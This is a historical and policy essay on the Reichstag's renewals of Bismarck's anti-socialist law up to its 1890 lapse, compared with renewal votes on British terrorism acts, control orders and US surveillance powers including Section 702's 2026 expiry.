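At the first reading, on 27 January 1888, Singer, speaking for the Social Democrats, accused the Berlin police of paying men who incited anarchist crimes. The party had prepared the attack by publishing cases in its newspaper from December, and its deputies had given the house a printed memorandum. Bebel wrote to Wilhelm Liebknecht, another party leader, that the stories had come as if made to order for the new bill.

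Singer knew that the government would call the cases lies, so he and Bebel had written to Fischer, the police captain in Zürich who was investigating two suspected agents. They listed what the men had reportedly confessed and asked whether it was true. Fischer replied that confessions and witnesses had confirmed every point except one about a contact in New York. The Neue Zeitung für das Großherzogthum Oldenburg, a newspaper hostile to the government, printed both letters a few days after the speech.

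The first agent, Karl Schröder, was a carpenter who had worked for the Berlin police for years, most recently for 250 marks a month. He knew leading anarchists, had attended an anarchist conference in Zürich in 1883, and had urged workers to use violence. The Swiss police found a chest of dynamite in his home. The second, Christian Haupt, had reported from Paris and Geneva for seven years. Krüger, a Berlin police official, had told him how to win the trust of Russian and Polish exiles and had written to him that the next attempt on the tsar's life would come from Geneva.

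Singer also read out a certified statement from a printer in Schaffhausen. In 1882 Schröder had ordered the anarchist newspaper *Freiheit* from him for a committee, in runs of 2,000 copies. The printer had produced about eight issues and said that Schröder was his only customer who had any money.

The letters established that the Berlin police paid both men and that one of them had incited violence, but not that Berlin had ordered him to do so. Singer inferred his larger charge, that the police fostered the crimes they needed, from these payments. Schröder had received the dynamite from two anarchists, and a spy who had won their trust might have had to hide it for them. The printer could not say where Schröder got his money, although Schröder's police salary is an obvious possibility.

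Puttkamer spoke for two hours without disproving the main facts. He denied that the government paid anyone to provoke crimes and complained that a Swiss official had revealed evidence from an open investigation. He also defended Ihring, a policeman who had joined workers' meetings under a false name. According to Singer, a lower court had relied on Puttkamer's good opinion of Ihring when it sentenced two workers to six months in prison for accusing the policeman of inciting crimes, but an appeal court had acquitted them. Puttkamer still called Ihring an honourable official. When the debate resumed, Bebel spent much of a three-hour speech on further cases.

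The Social Democrats also used the debates to reach people outside the Reichstag. On 17 February Bebel gave what amounted to a lecture on his party's aims. The police could not ban a faithful report of a parliamentary sitting, and a verbatim reprint of that day's official record appeared in Nuremberg the same year.

### The National Liberals hold firm

The bill needed the National Liberals, who held 99 of the alliance's 220 seats. The Centre had returned to opposition after Bismarck tried to weaken it in the election, and even Reichensperger, who had once spoken for its more accommodating wing, now refused any renewal. The government had not consulted the National Liberals, and in December their main newspaper declared that they could not accept the loss of citizenship. The paper also opposed a five-year term because it regarded regular renewals as a protection against abuse, which it said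 had become frequent.

Some right-wing National Liberals proposed a compromise that would renew the law for five years and intern socialist leaders instead of exiling them. The Free Conservatives liked the idea, but its proposers stopped promoting it when the government published the full bill in mid-January. On 28 January Marquardsen announced that the National Liberals had decided unanimously to renew the law for two years and reject all the new provisions.

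The National Liberals had already turned against the new penalties in December, more than a month before Singer's speech. His evidence probably made it harder for them to back down, and it subdued the Free Conservatives. The National Liberals demanded an investigation and punishment for the abuses, but they still voted to leave the existing powers with the same police.

Deputies could easily strike out the new penalties without risking the old law because the bill put them in separate articles. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *von Puttkamer*, an index entry on the minister's speeches, shows that the first article set the length of the renewal, the second and third contained the tougher rules, and the house debated the renewal separately from those rules.

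After three sittings, a committee of 28 recommended renewing the law unchanged for two years. Its members included Bebel, the first Social Democrat to sit on a committee considering the law, after Bamberger had offered to ask his party to give up a seat. In committee, the alliance voted down Windthorst's amendments, mostly without debate, and he did not bring them back to the full house. Puttkamer accepted the two-year term, and the house approved the renewal by 164 votes to 80. Only eight Centre deputies voted for it, and 46 were absent.

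Wilhelm I died on 9 March, and the renewal nearly failed because his son Friedrich III, who shared many of the left liberals' views, refused to sign it. Bismarck went to the empress and threatened to resign, arguing that the emperor had no veto over a law that the Reichstag and the Bundesrat had properly passed. Friedrich signed on 18 March.

### The four renewals compared

| Date | Term asked | Term granted | Tally | Changes to the text | Decisive factor |
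|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1880 | 5 years | 3 years 6 months | 191 to 94 | Reichstag deputies exempt from section 28 at the seat of parliament during sessions | The majority of 1878 still held |
| May 1884 | 2 years | 2 years | 189 to 157 | None | Fear of an election; 39 Centre votes and 26 Free-minded ones (27 by the Social Democrats' count) |
| April 1886 | 5 years | 2 years | 169 to 137 | None | 27 Centre votes and the opposition's absences |
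| February 1888 | 5 years, with new penalties | 2 years | 164 to 80 | None | The alliance's majority, on the National Liberals' terms |

The deputies had the most success with the length of the terms. They shortened every term the government requested except those that were already short, though the government may have asked for more than it expected to get. If the Reichstag had granted the five years requested in 1888, the law would have run until 1893, and the deputies could not have ended it in January 1890 simply by refusing to renew it.

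The renewals also exposed abuses, but the opposition could raise abuses at other times too. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index lists 17 reports on the minor state of siege that the house debated between 1879 and 1889, four of them on the same day as a reading of a renewal bill. In June 1882, with no renewal pending, the Social Democrat Karl Grillenberger asked the government in the house why secret agents were following his party's deputies. A permanent law with the same reporting duty would have given the opposition many chances to complain. The renewals added a debate on the whole law, at a time when the government needed votes and its minister had to answer. The Social Democrats saved much of their best evidence for the renewal debate of 1888.

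The defeat of the harsher rules in 1888 is weaker evidence for expiry dates than it looks. Under a permanent law, the government would still have needed a majority for new penalties, and the National Liberals could have refused them just as easily. The expiry date even gave Bismarck a regular opportunity to ask for harsher rules, as he had hoped when he accepted a short term in 1878. The main benefit of the expiry date was that the government had to accept an unchanged law or lose it, so it could not hold out for the new penalties.

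None of the votes took away a power that the police were using against ordinary party members. The 1880 exemption protected deputies, and that year's resolution on collections interpreted the law without changing it. In 1884 and 1886 a majority supported specific limits but lost them when the amended bill came to a vote. By 1888 the deputies knew the most about the police but had the least chance of restraining them, because the parties that wanted renewal no longer needed other votes.

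Support for renewal in the Centre shrank from 39 votes in 1884 to 27 in 1886 and 8 in 1888. Some of those deputies may have changed their minds because of the law's record, and Reichensperger objected that the government wanted to make an emergency measure permanent. But the sharpest fall came after Bismarck had turned against their party. The National Liberals are a better example of learning, although they voted for the law each time. By 1888 Miquel and the party's main newspaper had concluded that the law did more harm than good, and many of its deputies saw the new term as a last extension to give the government time to write a replacement.

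## Why the law lapsed in 1890

Within days of the Reichstag debates of February 1888, the National Liberals' main newspaper, the *National-Zeitung*, condemned the law the party had just voted to renew. It complained that the police had persecuted a doctrine rather than punishing its excesses, and had treated every attempt by workers to improve their conditions as socialist. It wanted the courts to deal with offenders under the ordinary criminal law. Instead, the government used the law's new two-year term to prepare a permanent special law.

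### The general law of 1889

Puttkamer lost the interior ministry in 1888, and his successor, Herrfurth, applied the law more mildly. Expulsions almost stopped, because officials had come to think that expelling people did more harm than good. In July 1888 Herrfurth proposed a commission to draft a replacement within ordinary law, and the other ministers agreed. Bismarck told them to renew the existing law unchanged. He argued that nobody could word a general law so that it hit the Social Democrats and spared everyone else.

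In February 1889 Bismarck set out to show the National Liberals that the general law they had been asking for would be worse than the special law against the socialists. His ministers drafted the general law as harshly as they could. It threatened up to three years in prison for publicly presenting the foundations of the state or society as objectionable, and it named religion, the monarchy, marriage, the family and property. The liberals and the Centre were outraged because it could plainly be used against them, and a Bundesrat committee quietly dropped it that spring.

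Bismarck's manoeuvre reflected a real difficulty. The 1878 law unfairly singled out one movement, but this also limited whom officials could punish under it. A neutral rule that reached the same people needed much broader wording. Wilhelm Kulemann, a National Liberal whom Miquel had asked to write a replacement, reached the same conclusion after long study. He proposed a permanent special law with tight definitions, administrative courts to apply it, and no power to expel.

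### A bill with no end date

On 25 October 1889 the government introduced its own bill in the Reichstag, which removed the law's expiry date. In return, the bill let people appeal to the courts against police orders and allowed only judges to sit on the complaints commission. The government also gave up its powers to bar convicted agitators from particular towns and to close the businesses of convicted innkeepers and booksellers, which the authorities had hardly ever used. Herrfurth had advised the other ministers to offer only such concessions, so that the government would not lose too much if the Reichstag cut more and kept the time limit anyway.

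The bill kept the minor state of siege and made it harsher. People expelled under it would need official permission to go home even after it had ended.

Herrfurth gave the house two reasons for dropping the expiry date. He said it had prevented lasting success, and that the renewal debates had given the socialists constant opportunities for propaganda. The second reason is useful evidence of the debates' effect because it comes from someone who opposed them. Ministers usually had a hard time in these debates and wanted to be rid of them.

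The *National-Zeitung* at first insisted on a time limit, arguing that the Reichstag could not do without the control that renewals gave it. Within about ten days it gave way. The National Liberals had defended the expiry date since 1878 as their protection against abuse, but they now offered to accept a permanent law if one power, the minor state of siege, was removed. Miquel privately thought that the whole law should go, but he put the alliance with the two conservative parties first.

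There was a case for making the law permanent in exchange for ending expulsion, which had done some of the worst damage and had survived four renewals. But the police would have kept their powers over societies, meetings and newspapers indefinitely. Peter Reichensperger of the Centre opposed the bill partly because the Reichstag would lose its control over how officials applied the law.

A committee worked on the bill from 12 November to 4 December. The alliance parties voted down a Free-minded motion for another two-year term. The committee refused to exempt election meetings from the ban, and Kulemann withdrew his tighter definitions because hardly anyone in his own party supported them. The committee then struck out the minor state of siege by 20 votes to 8. Nobbe, a Free Conservative, had suggested keeping the power to expel and putting an expiry date on that power alone, but the government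 refused.

The Conservatives now planned to reject the weakened bill in committee, with the opposition's help, so that the full house would start again from the government's text. Windthorst saw this, and he wanted the alliance parties to quarrel in public before the February election. He and his Centre colleagues therefore voted for the bill, although they opposed it, and it went to the full house by 19 votes to 9.

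### Bismarck's silence and the vote of 25 January

Bismarck spent the autumn on his estate at Friedrichsruh. Helldorff, the Conservative leader, visited him there on 25 November and asked for a statement that the government would accept the bill without the expulsion power. Conservative deputies could then have told their voters that they were helping the chancellor. The request had a precedent, since in 1878 the Bundesrat had approved the Reichstag's changes before the final vote.

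Bismarck refused, although he told Helldorff that he cared more about the alliance than about the law. He wanted the deputies to take the blame for weakening it, and to be free to ask for expulsions again later. Helldorff returned to Berlin and told people that the government would never accept the weaker version.

By mid-January the emperor and the leaders of all three alliance parties wanted to put the matter off until after the election. They had time, because the existing law ran until 30 September. Bismarck nevertheless telegraphed around 20 January to demand the second reading.

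On 23 January the house passed the committee's text, which made the law permanent and left out expulsions, by 166 votes to 111. The Conservatives let it through so that they could still choose either way at the final vote. Helldorff warned that they would reject the text then unless the government said it would accept it.

Wilhelm II, who had become emperor in June 1888, called his ministers to a Crown Council the next evening. Bismarck (1921) recounts the meeting in his memoir *Kaiser vs. Bismarck*. Bismarck's deputy, Karl Heinrich von Boetticher, proposed giving up the power to expel, and the emperor agreed at once. According to the memoir, Bismarck answered that the government should wait for the Reichstag's decision. If the house passed an inadequate law, the government would have to accept it. If it passed nothing, there would be a "vacuum", and the government would wait for some serious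 outrage before acting. Wilhelm objected that he could not risk bloodshed at the start of his reign. Most of the ministers sided with Bismarck, and the emperor gave way.

No statement came on 25 January, and the Conservatives voted with the Centre, the Free-minded Party and the Social Democrats. The bill failed by 169 votes to 98, with about a third of the deputies absent. The Spectator reported that the Conservatives thought the bill absurd without the expulsion clause. If 36 of the no votes had been yes votes, the bill would have passed by 134 to 133, and Germany would have had a permanent anti-socialist law.

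### From the vote to 30 September

The defeat of the bill left the existing law unchanged. The police kept all their powers, including expulsion, for another eight months, and the government was free to introduce a new bill.

The election of 20 February 1890 made renewing the law much harder. The Social Democrats' vote rose from about 763,000 in 1887 to 1,427,000, or from 10% to nearly 20%, and they won more votes than any other party. Their seats rose from 11 to 35. They would have won many more if Germany had redrawn its constituencies since 1871, because their voters had moved into cities that had too few deputies. The three alliance parties fell from 220 seats to about 130.

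Bismarck responded by proposing a harsher bill to the emperor on 25 February. It would bring back expulsion and add loss of citizenship, a penalty the Reichstag had refused in 1888. He expected the new house to refuse as well. His plan was for the government to dissolve it then, several times if necessary. If that failed, the German princes would set the constitution aside and write a new one without a secret ballot or votes for Social Democrats. The army would deal with any unrest. Wilhelm agreed on the spot, and on 2 March Bismarck told his ministers there would be "no surrender".

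Two days later, on 4 March, the emperor changed his mind after Helldorff warned him that the bill would certainly lead to a dissolution and that the alliance parties would lose still more seats. That afternoon Wilhelm told Bismarck that the government would not bring the bill in the coming session, because it had no chance of passing and would only give the opposition another opportunity for scandal. He said the existing law should run out, and the government could think again when the propertied classes felt a greater need for protection. Bismarck gave in without arguing.

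He offered his resignation on 18 March. The law ended at midnight on 30 September, as German History in Documents and Images records.

### What Bismarck intended

German History in Documents and Images describes the deputies as considerably confused about what Bismarck really wanted when they voted in January. Historians have disagreed about his intentions ever since. Delbrück (1912), in *Bismarck's Last Political Idea*, argued that Bismarck deliberately caused the law to lapse. On this account, the lapse would have emboldened the Social Democrats, a large army bill would have provoked the Reichstag, and street fighting in Berlin would have given Bismarck an excuse to change the constitution. Delbrück cites remarks from December 1889 and from 1892 in which Bismarck spoke of taking the vote away from Social Democrats. These remarks are good evidence that he wanted to do so, but they do not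 establish that he wanted the renewal bill to fail in January.

Bismarck's letters from January 1890 suggest that he did not intend the law to lapse. On 10 January he wrote to the Prussian ministers that the government could accept a weakened law once the Reichstag had passed it, and he told them so again on the afternoon before the Crown Council. Robert Lucius, by then a minister, wrote this down, and the emperor later ordered him to cut the sentence from his memoirs. Wilhelm apparently wanted Bismarck to bear the blame for the lapse. Helldorff, whose party had brought the bill down, also blamed Bismarck in a published account. Bismarck's memoir is no more impartial, but he wrote the letters before anyone knew how the vote would go.

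Alternatively, Bismarck may no longer have cared much about the alliance, whatever he told Helldorff. Röhl (1966), in *The Disintegration of the Kartell and the Politics of Bismarck's Fall*, thinks that earlier historians underestimated how far he had broken with it. According to Röhl, Bismarck began making overtures to Catholics in the summer of 1889, when he became willing to let an exiled religious order return. The day after the vote, he was urging the Prussian ministers to free priests from military service. If he was looking for new partners in the Centre Party, he had less reason to help his old ones resolve a quarrel.

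Separating January from the weeks after the election resolves much of the disagreement. Bismarck's plan for a confrontation in late February is well documented. Röhl notes that as late as 13 March he approved orders for army commanders to prepare rooms for imprisoning socialist agitators. Abrams treats Bismarck's apparent plan to create a constitutional crisis over renewal as the trigger for his fall. In January he more probably expected the Conservatives to give way, as the National Liberals had often done, and misjudged them. His talk of a vacuum suggests that he was prepared for a lapse, and perhaps not very worried by it.

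### Three explanations for the lapse

The expiry date looks most useful if the law lapsed because the Reichstag had learned that it was excessive. That explanation is largely right for the power to expel people. The National Liberals had voted to renew this power in 1888, but this time they refused, arguing that officials used it arbitrarily, that it destroyed people's livelihoods and that it spread socialism to the countryside. They could support the last point by quoting the government's own written reasons of 1888.

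The National Liberals had other reasons to hold firm. They had told voters in 1888 that they would not renew the law in the same form, and they feared losing seats to the Free-minded Party if they backed down. Miquel also hoped to please the new emperor, who preferred to win workers over with labour protection. It is hard to say how much each reason counted, but the party had known about the abuses for years, so the approaching election may better explain why it held firm then.

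However, the Reichstag's judgment does not fully explain why the law lapsed. On 23 January a clear majority voted to keep the bans on societies, meetings and newspapers permanently. Two days later about 60 more deputies voted no, and most of them must have been Conservatives who thought the bill too weak. The 169 votes against it came from both these deputies and those who found the law too harsh.

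The split in the alliance explains the vote of 25 January much better. The National Liberals would not accept the bill with the expulsion clause, the Conservatives would not accept it without that clause unless Bismarck asked them to, and he would not ask. Some Conservatives on the party's right wing welcomed the deadlock because they wanted to break the alliance anyway. But the quarrel over one clause did not have to end the law, because the parties had eight months to settle it before the law expired, and many of them expected to do so after the election. Conservative newspapers were already writing about a new bill in January.

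The quarrel between emperor and chancellor explains why no such bill came. Röhl (2014), in *Bismarck's fall from power (1889–1890)*, dates their first break to November 1887, before Wilhelm came to the throne. In January 1890 Wilhelm wanted Bismarck to make the concession that would have gotten the permanent law passed. If Bismarck had agreed, the police would have kept most of their powers for as long as the Bundesrat liked. Wilhelm's pressure probably hardened the resistance of Bismarck, who suspected the party leaders of plotting with the emperor. But in March Wilhelm refused a harsher bill, which let the law end.

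Wilhelm dropped the bill in March mainly because he had been told that it could not pass. Voters had elected a new Reichstag in which the Social Democrats, the Centre and the left liberals held about 220 of the 397 seats. Overreach had little to do with his decision, though he also disliked the prospect of bloodshed and did not want to depend on Bismarck.

The alliance's split defeated the bill in January, the election removed the majority that might still have renewed the law, and in March the emperor decided not to fight the new Reichstag. The Reichstag's experience of the law mattered mostly in the January defeat, because it had made the National Liberals unwilling to vote for expulsions again.

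### If the law had been permanent

If the Reichstag had passed the law in 1878 without an expiry date, and the same quarrels had taken place in 1890, the three decisive events would have had very different effects.

| Event in 1890 | Effect on the expiring law | Effect on a permanent law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January: the Reichstag rejects the amended bill | No renewal, so the law is due to end on 30 September | The law of 1878 stays in force, with expulsions |
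| 20 February: opponents of the law win a majority | The government has little hope of a new renewal | Opponents can pass a repeal bill, which the Bundesrat can reject |
| 4 March: the emperor refuses to introduce a new bill | The law runs out | The law stays in force |

If the law had been permanent, ending it in 1890 would have required the opposition to agree on a repeal bill in the new Reichstag. That was possible, although in 1883 the Centre and the Progressives had criticised the law but declined to vote for the Social Democrats' motion against it. The Bundesrat would also have had to consent, which in practice required the support of the emperor and his new chancellor. Wilhelm was content to let the law expire while keeping open the option of another one later. He would have been much less willing to abolish a working law himself, months after the Social Democrats had won more votes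 than any other party, and to take the blame for any riot that followed. Repeal might have come within a few years, but it was unlikely in 1890.

Without an expiry date, the law would therefore have survived the deadlock. The date also gave the National Liberals bargaining power, because they could threaten to let the law lapse. Under a permanent law, the government would have had no need to offer concessions in 1889.

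A majority of deputies had not been persuaded that the law should end, and in January 1890 they voted by 166 to 111 to remove its expiry date. A permanent law would probably have survived the election and the emperor's change of mind, because the new majority could not have repealed it without the Bundesrat's consent. The expiry date was the main safeguard in the law of 1878, and it came within 36 votes of being abolished in a vote that was needed because the law was due to expire.

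In January 1890 the coming lapse was close to accidental, because most deputies wanted to keep some version of the law but could not agree on which. By September it no longer was, because voters had elected a Reichstag with a majority against the law. A good safeguard with an expiry date would also have lapsed if two groups of its supporters had quarrelled over one clause and the government had kept silent out of pride.

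## What happens when modern security laws come up for renewal

Governments still pass harsh security laws after attacks and give them expiry dates to reassure doubters. In Britain and the United States, four sets of such powers have reached a total of 48 expiry dates since 1974. Legislators renewed the powers almost every time, usually without changing the text, so the Reichstag's first four renewal votes look fairly typical. The few renewals that narrowed a power have some features in common.

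### Britain's temporary terrorism acts

On 21 November 1974 the Irish Republican Army's bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham pubs. Within eight days Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. It banned the IRA and gave the police wide powers of arrest and detention. Ministers could also issue exclusion orders, which barred a person without trial from Great Britain or Northern Ireland, much as the German police had expelled socialists from Berlin.

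The powers in Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 lapsed unless both Houses of Parliament renewed them, every six months at first and every year from March 1976. Anderson (2014), then the official reviewer of Britain's terrorism legislation, notes in *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* that the renewal debates never led to repeal. Parliament renewed the powers about 24 times and replaced the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The Terrorism Act 2000 then made most of the powers permanent.

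At each renewal, members could accept or reject a minister's order but could not amend it. The 1988 debate lasted 90 minutes, and members spent much of it on the government's plans for the next Act, which the BBC had reported before Parliament heard of them. According to Hansard's *Prevention of Terrorism* (1988), Roy Hattersley of the Labour opposition told the House it would never have passed the original law if members had thought it would become permanent. He also pointed out that the police had held 113 people in 1987 on suspicion of Northern Irish terrorism and charged only ten.

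The annual votes did more good indirectly, through the reviews that followed them. In the renewal debate of March 1977 the Home Secretary, Merlyn Rees, said that people worried about civil liberties needed independent information, and Lord Shackleton's review followed in 1978. It led to a seven-day limit on detention at ports, better safeguards after arrest and quarterly statistics. In 1982 Labour abstained on the renewal, as the Irish Left Archive's *Prevention of Terrorism Act* records, and the government promised another review. Lord Jellicoe, who carried it out, called the annual debates brief and perfunctory and proposed requiring Parliament to pass the whole law again periodically.

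Parliament accepted much of this. The 1984 Act had a five-year limit and more safeguards, but it also extended the arrest and port powers to international terrorism, as Jellicoe had recommended. In *Taking Liberties*, the journalist Paul Anderson (1996) found that each new version of the Act significantly expanded the powers. The full rewrites therefore changed the law much more than the annual votes did, adding both safeguards and powers.

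In 1987 the official reviewer, Lord Colville, advised the government to abolish exclusion orders. The Home Secretary, Douglas Hurd, refused, and Parliament kept the power for another ten years, though ministers used it less and less. There were 248 orders in force in 1982 and 74 in 1994, according to a written answer in Hansard (1998), and 22 when Labour took office in 1997. In 1998 the new Home Secretary, Jack Straw, left the power out of the annual order, against the advice of Colville's successor. He said in the debate that the orders "were already withering on the vine" (Hansard 1998). German officials had likewise almost stopped expelling people before the National Liberals refused to renew the power to do so.

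Because of a drafting mistake, the same renewal order failed to renew two parts of the Act, which covered certain security offences and police cordons. Nobody noticed, and Parliament approved another faulty order in 1999. The Attorney General told Parliament that the mistake came to light only because a government lawyer read an article in *Criminal Law Week* (Hansard, 1999). Straw apologised in June 1999 and revived the powers by order after a 15-month lapse. The Irish Times' *Drafting error made parts of PTA legislation unenforceable* reports that prosecutors had to withdraw terrorist charges against an Algerian man. It is hard to believe members were examining the powers closely at these renewals if they did not notice that some had gone.

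### From detention to control orders

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. This power also needed regular renewal. When the Lords debated renewal in 2003, only four of them spoke, including the minister, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the detentions breached the European Convention on Human Rights.

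Under British law that ruling did not end the power, and ministers could have asked Parliament to renew it before it expired in March 2005. They chose not to, and replaced detention with control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on people suspected of terrorism but not convicted of it. The orders were milder than prison, but ministers could also impose them on British citizens.

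Parliament renewed control orders every year from 2006 to 2011 without changing the text. Thirteen MPs attended the Commons debate on the first renewal. Lord Carlile, the official reviewer at the time, later called such debates "a bit of a fiction, to be frank". The Lords by convention does not defeat orders of this kind, but opponents there forced votes in 2009 and 2010 and lost the second by 57 to 49.

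The coalition government that took office in 2010 replaced control orders in 2011 with a milder system that capped restrictions at two years. Carlile had recommended the cap, but Anderson attributes the reforms of that period mainly to the two governing parties' manifestos and voters' support for them. The last renewal, in March 2011, only kept control orders in force until the new law was ready, as the minister explained in Hansard's *Prevention and Suppression of Terrorism* (2011).

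The government preferred a five-year term for the new system, and an attempt to restore annual renewal failed. When that term ended in 2016, a Commons committee considered the renewal for 32 minutes, and the full House approved it without debate. The government had published its figures on the use of the powers 90 minutes before the committee met, and opposition members seem not to have seen them. So a longer gap between votes did not by itself produce a better review.

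### The PATRIOT Act's expiring sections

Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two a new expiry date. One of those two was section 215, which let the FBI obtain a court order for business records. Congress also added some safeguards, such as letting recipients of an order challenge it and requiring audits by the Justice Department's inspector general. The main effect of the expiry date was that most of the temporary provisions became permanent, roughly as Berman warned.

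Congress then renewed section 215 four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing it. Most members did not know that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. Senator Ron Wyden knew, and before the May 2011 vote he warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had interpreted the law, but secrecy rules stopped him from explaining. The German deputies, by contrast, could hear in open session whom the police had expelled.

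Edward Snowden's leak made the government's bulk collection of phone records public in June 2013. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The section was due to expire on 1 June. The Senate missed the deadline, but a day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed the power and ended the bulk collection.

Section 215 was due to expire in December 2019, and Congress extended it to March 2020. The two houses passed different versions of a longer renewal, and President Trump threatened a veto. Section 215 lapsed, leaving investigators with a narrower law from before 2001, except in investigations that had already begun. Both houses had voted to renew it in some form, so this lapse too was close to accidental.

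### Section 702 and the fight of 2026

In 2008, Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collected the messages of Americans in contact with those foreigners, and the FBI could search them without a warrant. Most arguments over renewing Section 702 are about those searches.

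Congress renewed the section without changes in 2012. In 2018 it required a court order for a small class of FBI criminal searches. In 2024 it made 56 changes, according to CyberScoop (2026), after court opinions released the year before had shown that the FBI repeatedly broke its own rules for searching Americans' data. The House rejected a general warrant requirement in a 212 to 212 tie. The 2024 law narrowed one part of the power but widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help, as the privacy company Proton complains. It set the next expiry date only two years ahead, for April 2026.

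Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, expected the 2024 reforms to help win support for renewing Section 702 without changes. But in April 2026 the House rejected both an 18-month extension without changes and a five-year extension with some changes, according to Mondaq's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* (2026). Congress then extended the section by ten days.

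On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill would have increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to justify its searches for Americans in writing, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reports that the bill also included an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, which the Senate's Republican leader would not support. Congress passed another short extension instead.

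The deal in that headline was a request to publish the latest secret court ruling on the programme within 15 days. It was a sensible attempt to give legislators more information before they voted. But the ruling had not been published by 22 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). By then the section was no longer in force.

CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reports that the Senate failed to advance a renewal of Section 702 on 5 June, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats. The House failed to pass a last short extension on 11 June, and the section expired the next day. Accounts of the cause differ. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. The Washington Examiner's *Congress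 misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* emphasises his choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist with a background in housing finance, as interim head of national intelligence. Senate Democrats withheld their votes over Pulte's appointment, while some Republicans held out for a warrant rule.

The surveillance has continued because the law allows existing court authorisations to remain in force until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target and will have to show probable cause. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Presidents similarly kept export controls going after their statute lapsed.

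This grace period changed the bargaining, because voting against renewal was less risky once members knew that collection would continue for nine months. The Brennan Center's campaign paper *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* complained that supporters were using the fear of surveillance going "dark" to make members accept a bill without reforms. The Reichstag had similar leeway in January 1890, when the existing law still had eight months to run.

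The midterm elections in November 2026 then gave the Democrats control of both houses from January. Supporters of the section wanted to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress met, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, favoured acting by then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes his prediction that waiting would produce "a very different 702". If he is right, the lapse has given critics a chance they did not have in April to narrow the power, though mostly because of an election.

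### The four cases side by side

| Power | Length of term | Renewals | Clean renewals | Renewals that changed the text | Lapses | What replaced the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention of Terrorism Acts, 1974 to 2001 | Six months, then a year | About 24 | About 23 | 1998 dropped exclusion orders | Two parts, March 1998 to June 1999 | The permanent Terrorism Act 2000 |
| Control orders, 2005 to 2011 | A year | 6 | 6 | None | None | A milder system with a two-year cap |
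| Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, from 2001 | Weeks to more than four years | 9 | 7 | 2006 added safeguards; 2015 ended bulk collection | A day or two in June 2015; again from March 2020 | A narrower law from before 2001 |
| Section 702, from 2008 | Days to six years | 7 | 5 | 2018 narrowed it slightly; 2024 narrowed and widened it | From June 2026 | Existing court authorisations until March 2027, then individual orders |

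The table leaves out the British Acts of 1976, 1984 and 1989, because Parliament passed them as new laws rather than renewal orders. It also leaves out the British detention power of 2001, which control orders replaced.

### Studies that count temporary laws

Few researchers have counted what happens to temporary laws in general. Partly to fill this gap, Bar-Siman-Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, combined several methods to study how Israel uses them. He found that most of the laws had expired, but that cannot show how often legislators catch an overbroad one. Israel's single-chamber parliament may also treat deadlines differently from Congress.

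*Sunset Legislation in Israel during the COVID-19 Pandemic* compares temporary laws with the main alternative, emergency regulations that the government issues itself. If ministers would otherwise act alone, parliament has more control under a temporary law, even one it renews without much thought.

Fagan and Bilgel's study of Congress does not show how often renewal votes catch overreach either, because it does not track the laws through to those votes.

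The American states have more experience with renewal than any national parliament. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. Like the Texas system, these laws closed agencies on set dates unless the legislature renewed them. By 1990, twelve states had stopped their reviews, about a third of those that had begun them.

The state record can show whether legislatures are willing to keep paying for reviews and whether they follow the advice they get. It is much less useful for judging restrictions on the public, because an agency has a budget, a staff and customers who will defend it, and many of the reviews concerned small boards that license a trade. The surveys also don't compare these agencies with similar ones that had no closing date, which legislatures sometimes reform too.

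### Estimating the catch rate and the risk of lapse

The four security cases allow only a rough estimate of how often renewal narrows a power. Of the 46 renewals in the table, five (11%) narrowed the power in some way. Nine of the 46 were American stopgaps that lasted weeks or months and that nobody intended as reviews. Without them, the rate is 5 in 37, or about 14%.

Only one of Britain's 30 renewals took away a power, and ministers had nearly stopped using it. In the United States, four of the seven renewals that lasted a year or more narrowed something, though only the one in 2015 stopped a large programme. The most likely reason for the difference is that Congress had to pass a new bill each time and could write changes into it. British members could only vote yes or no, and rejecting renewal would have abolished every power at once.

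These figures count every renewal, whether or not the law was overbroad. If half of the 37 longer renewals concerned a power that was too broad, and all five catches were among them, the rate roughly doubles to 27%. But these laws are famous because they were controversial, so legislators probably examined them more closely than most. For a renewal by bill every few years, a reasonable guess at the chance of catching an overbroad power is about 0.3, though anything from 0.1 to 0.6 would fit the evidence. For annual yes-or-no votes, the chance is probably below 0.1 at each vote.

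Legislators missed 4 of the 48 expiry dates, or 8%, counting the faulty British order. They missed 3 of 18 for the American laws and 1 of 30 for the British ones. The lapses of 2020 and 2026 may not have been accidental, since some members preferred a lapse to a renewal without reforms. Without those two, the overall rate of accidental lapses falls to about 4%. None of the four lapses cut off a power both immediately and for long, because the power was quickly revived, a grace period applied or, in Britain, nobody noticed the lapse.

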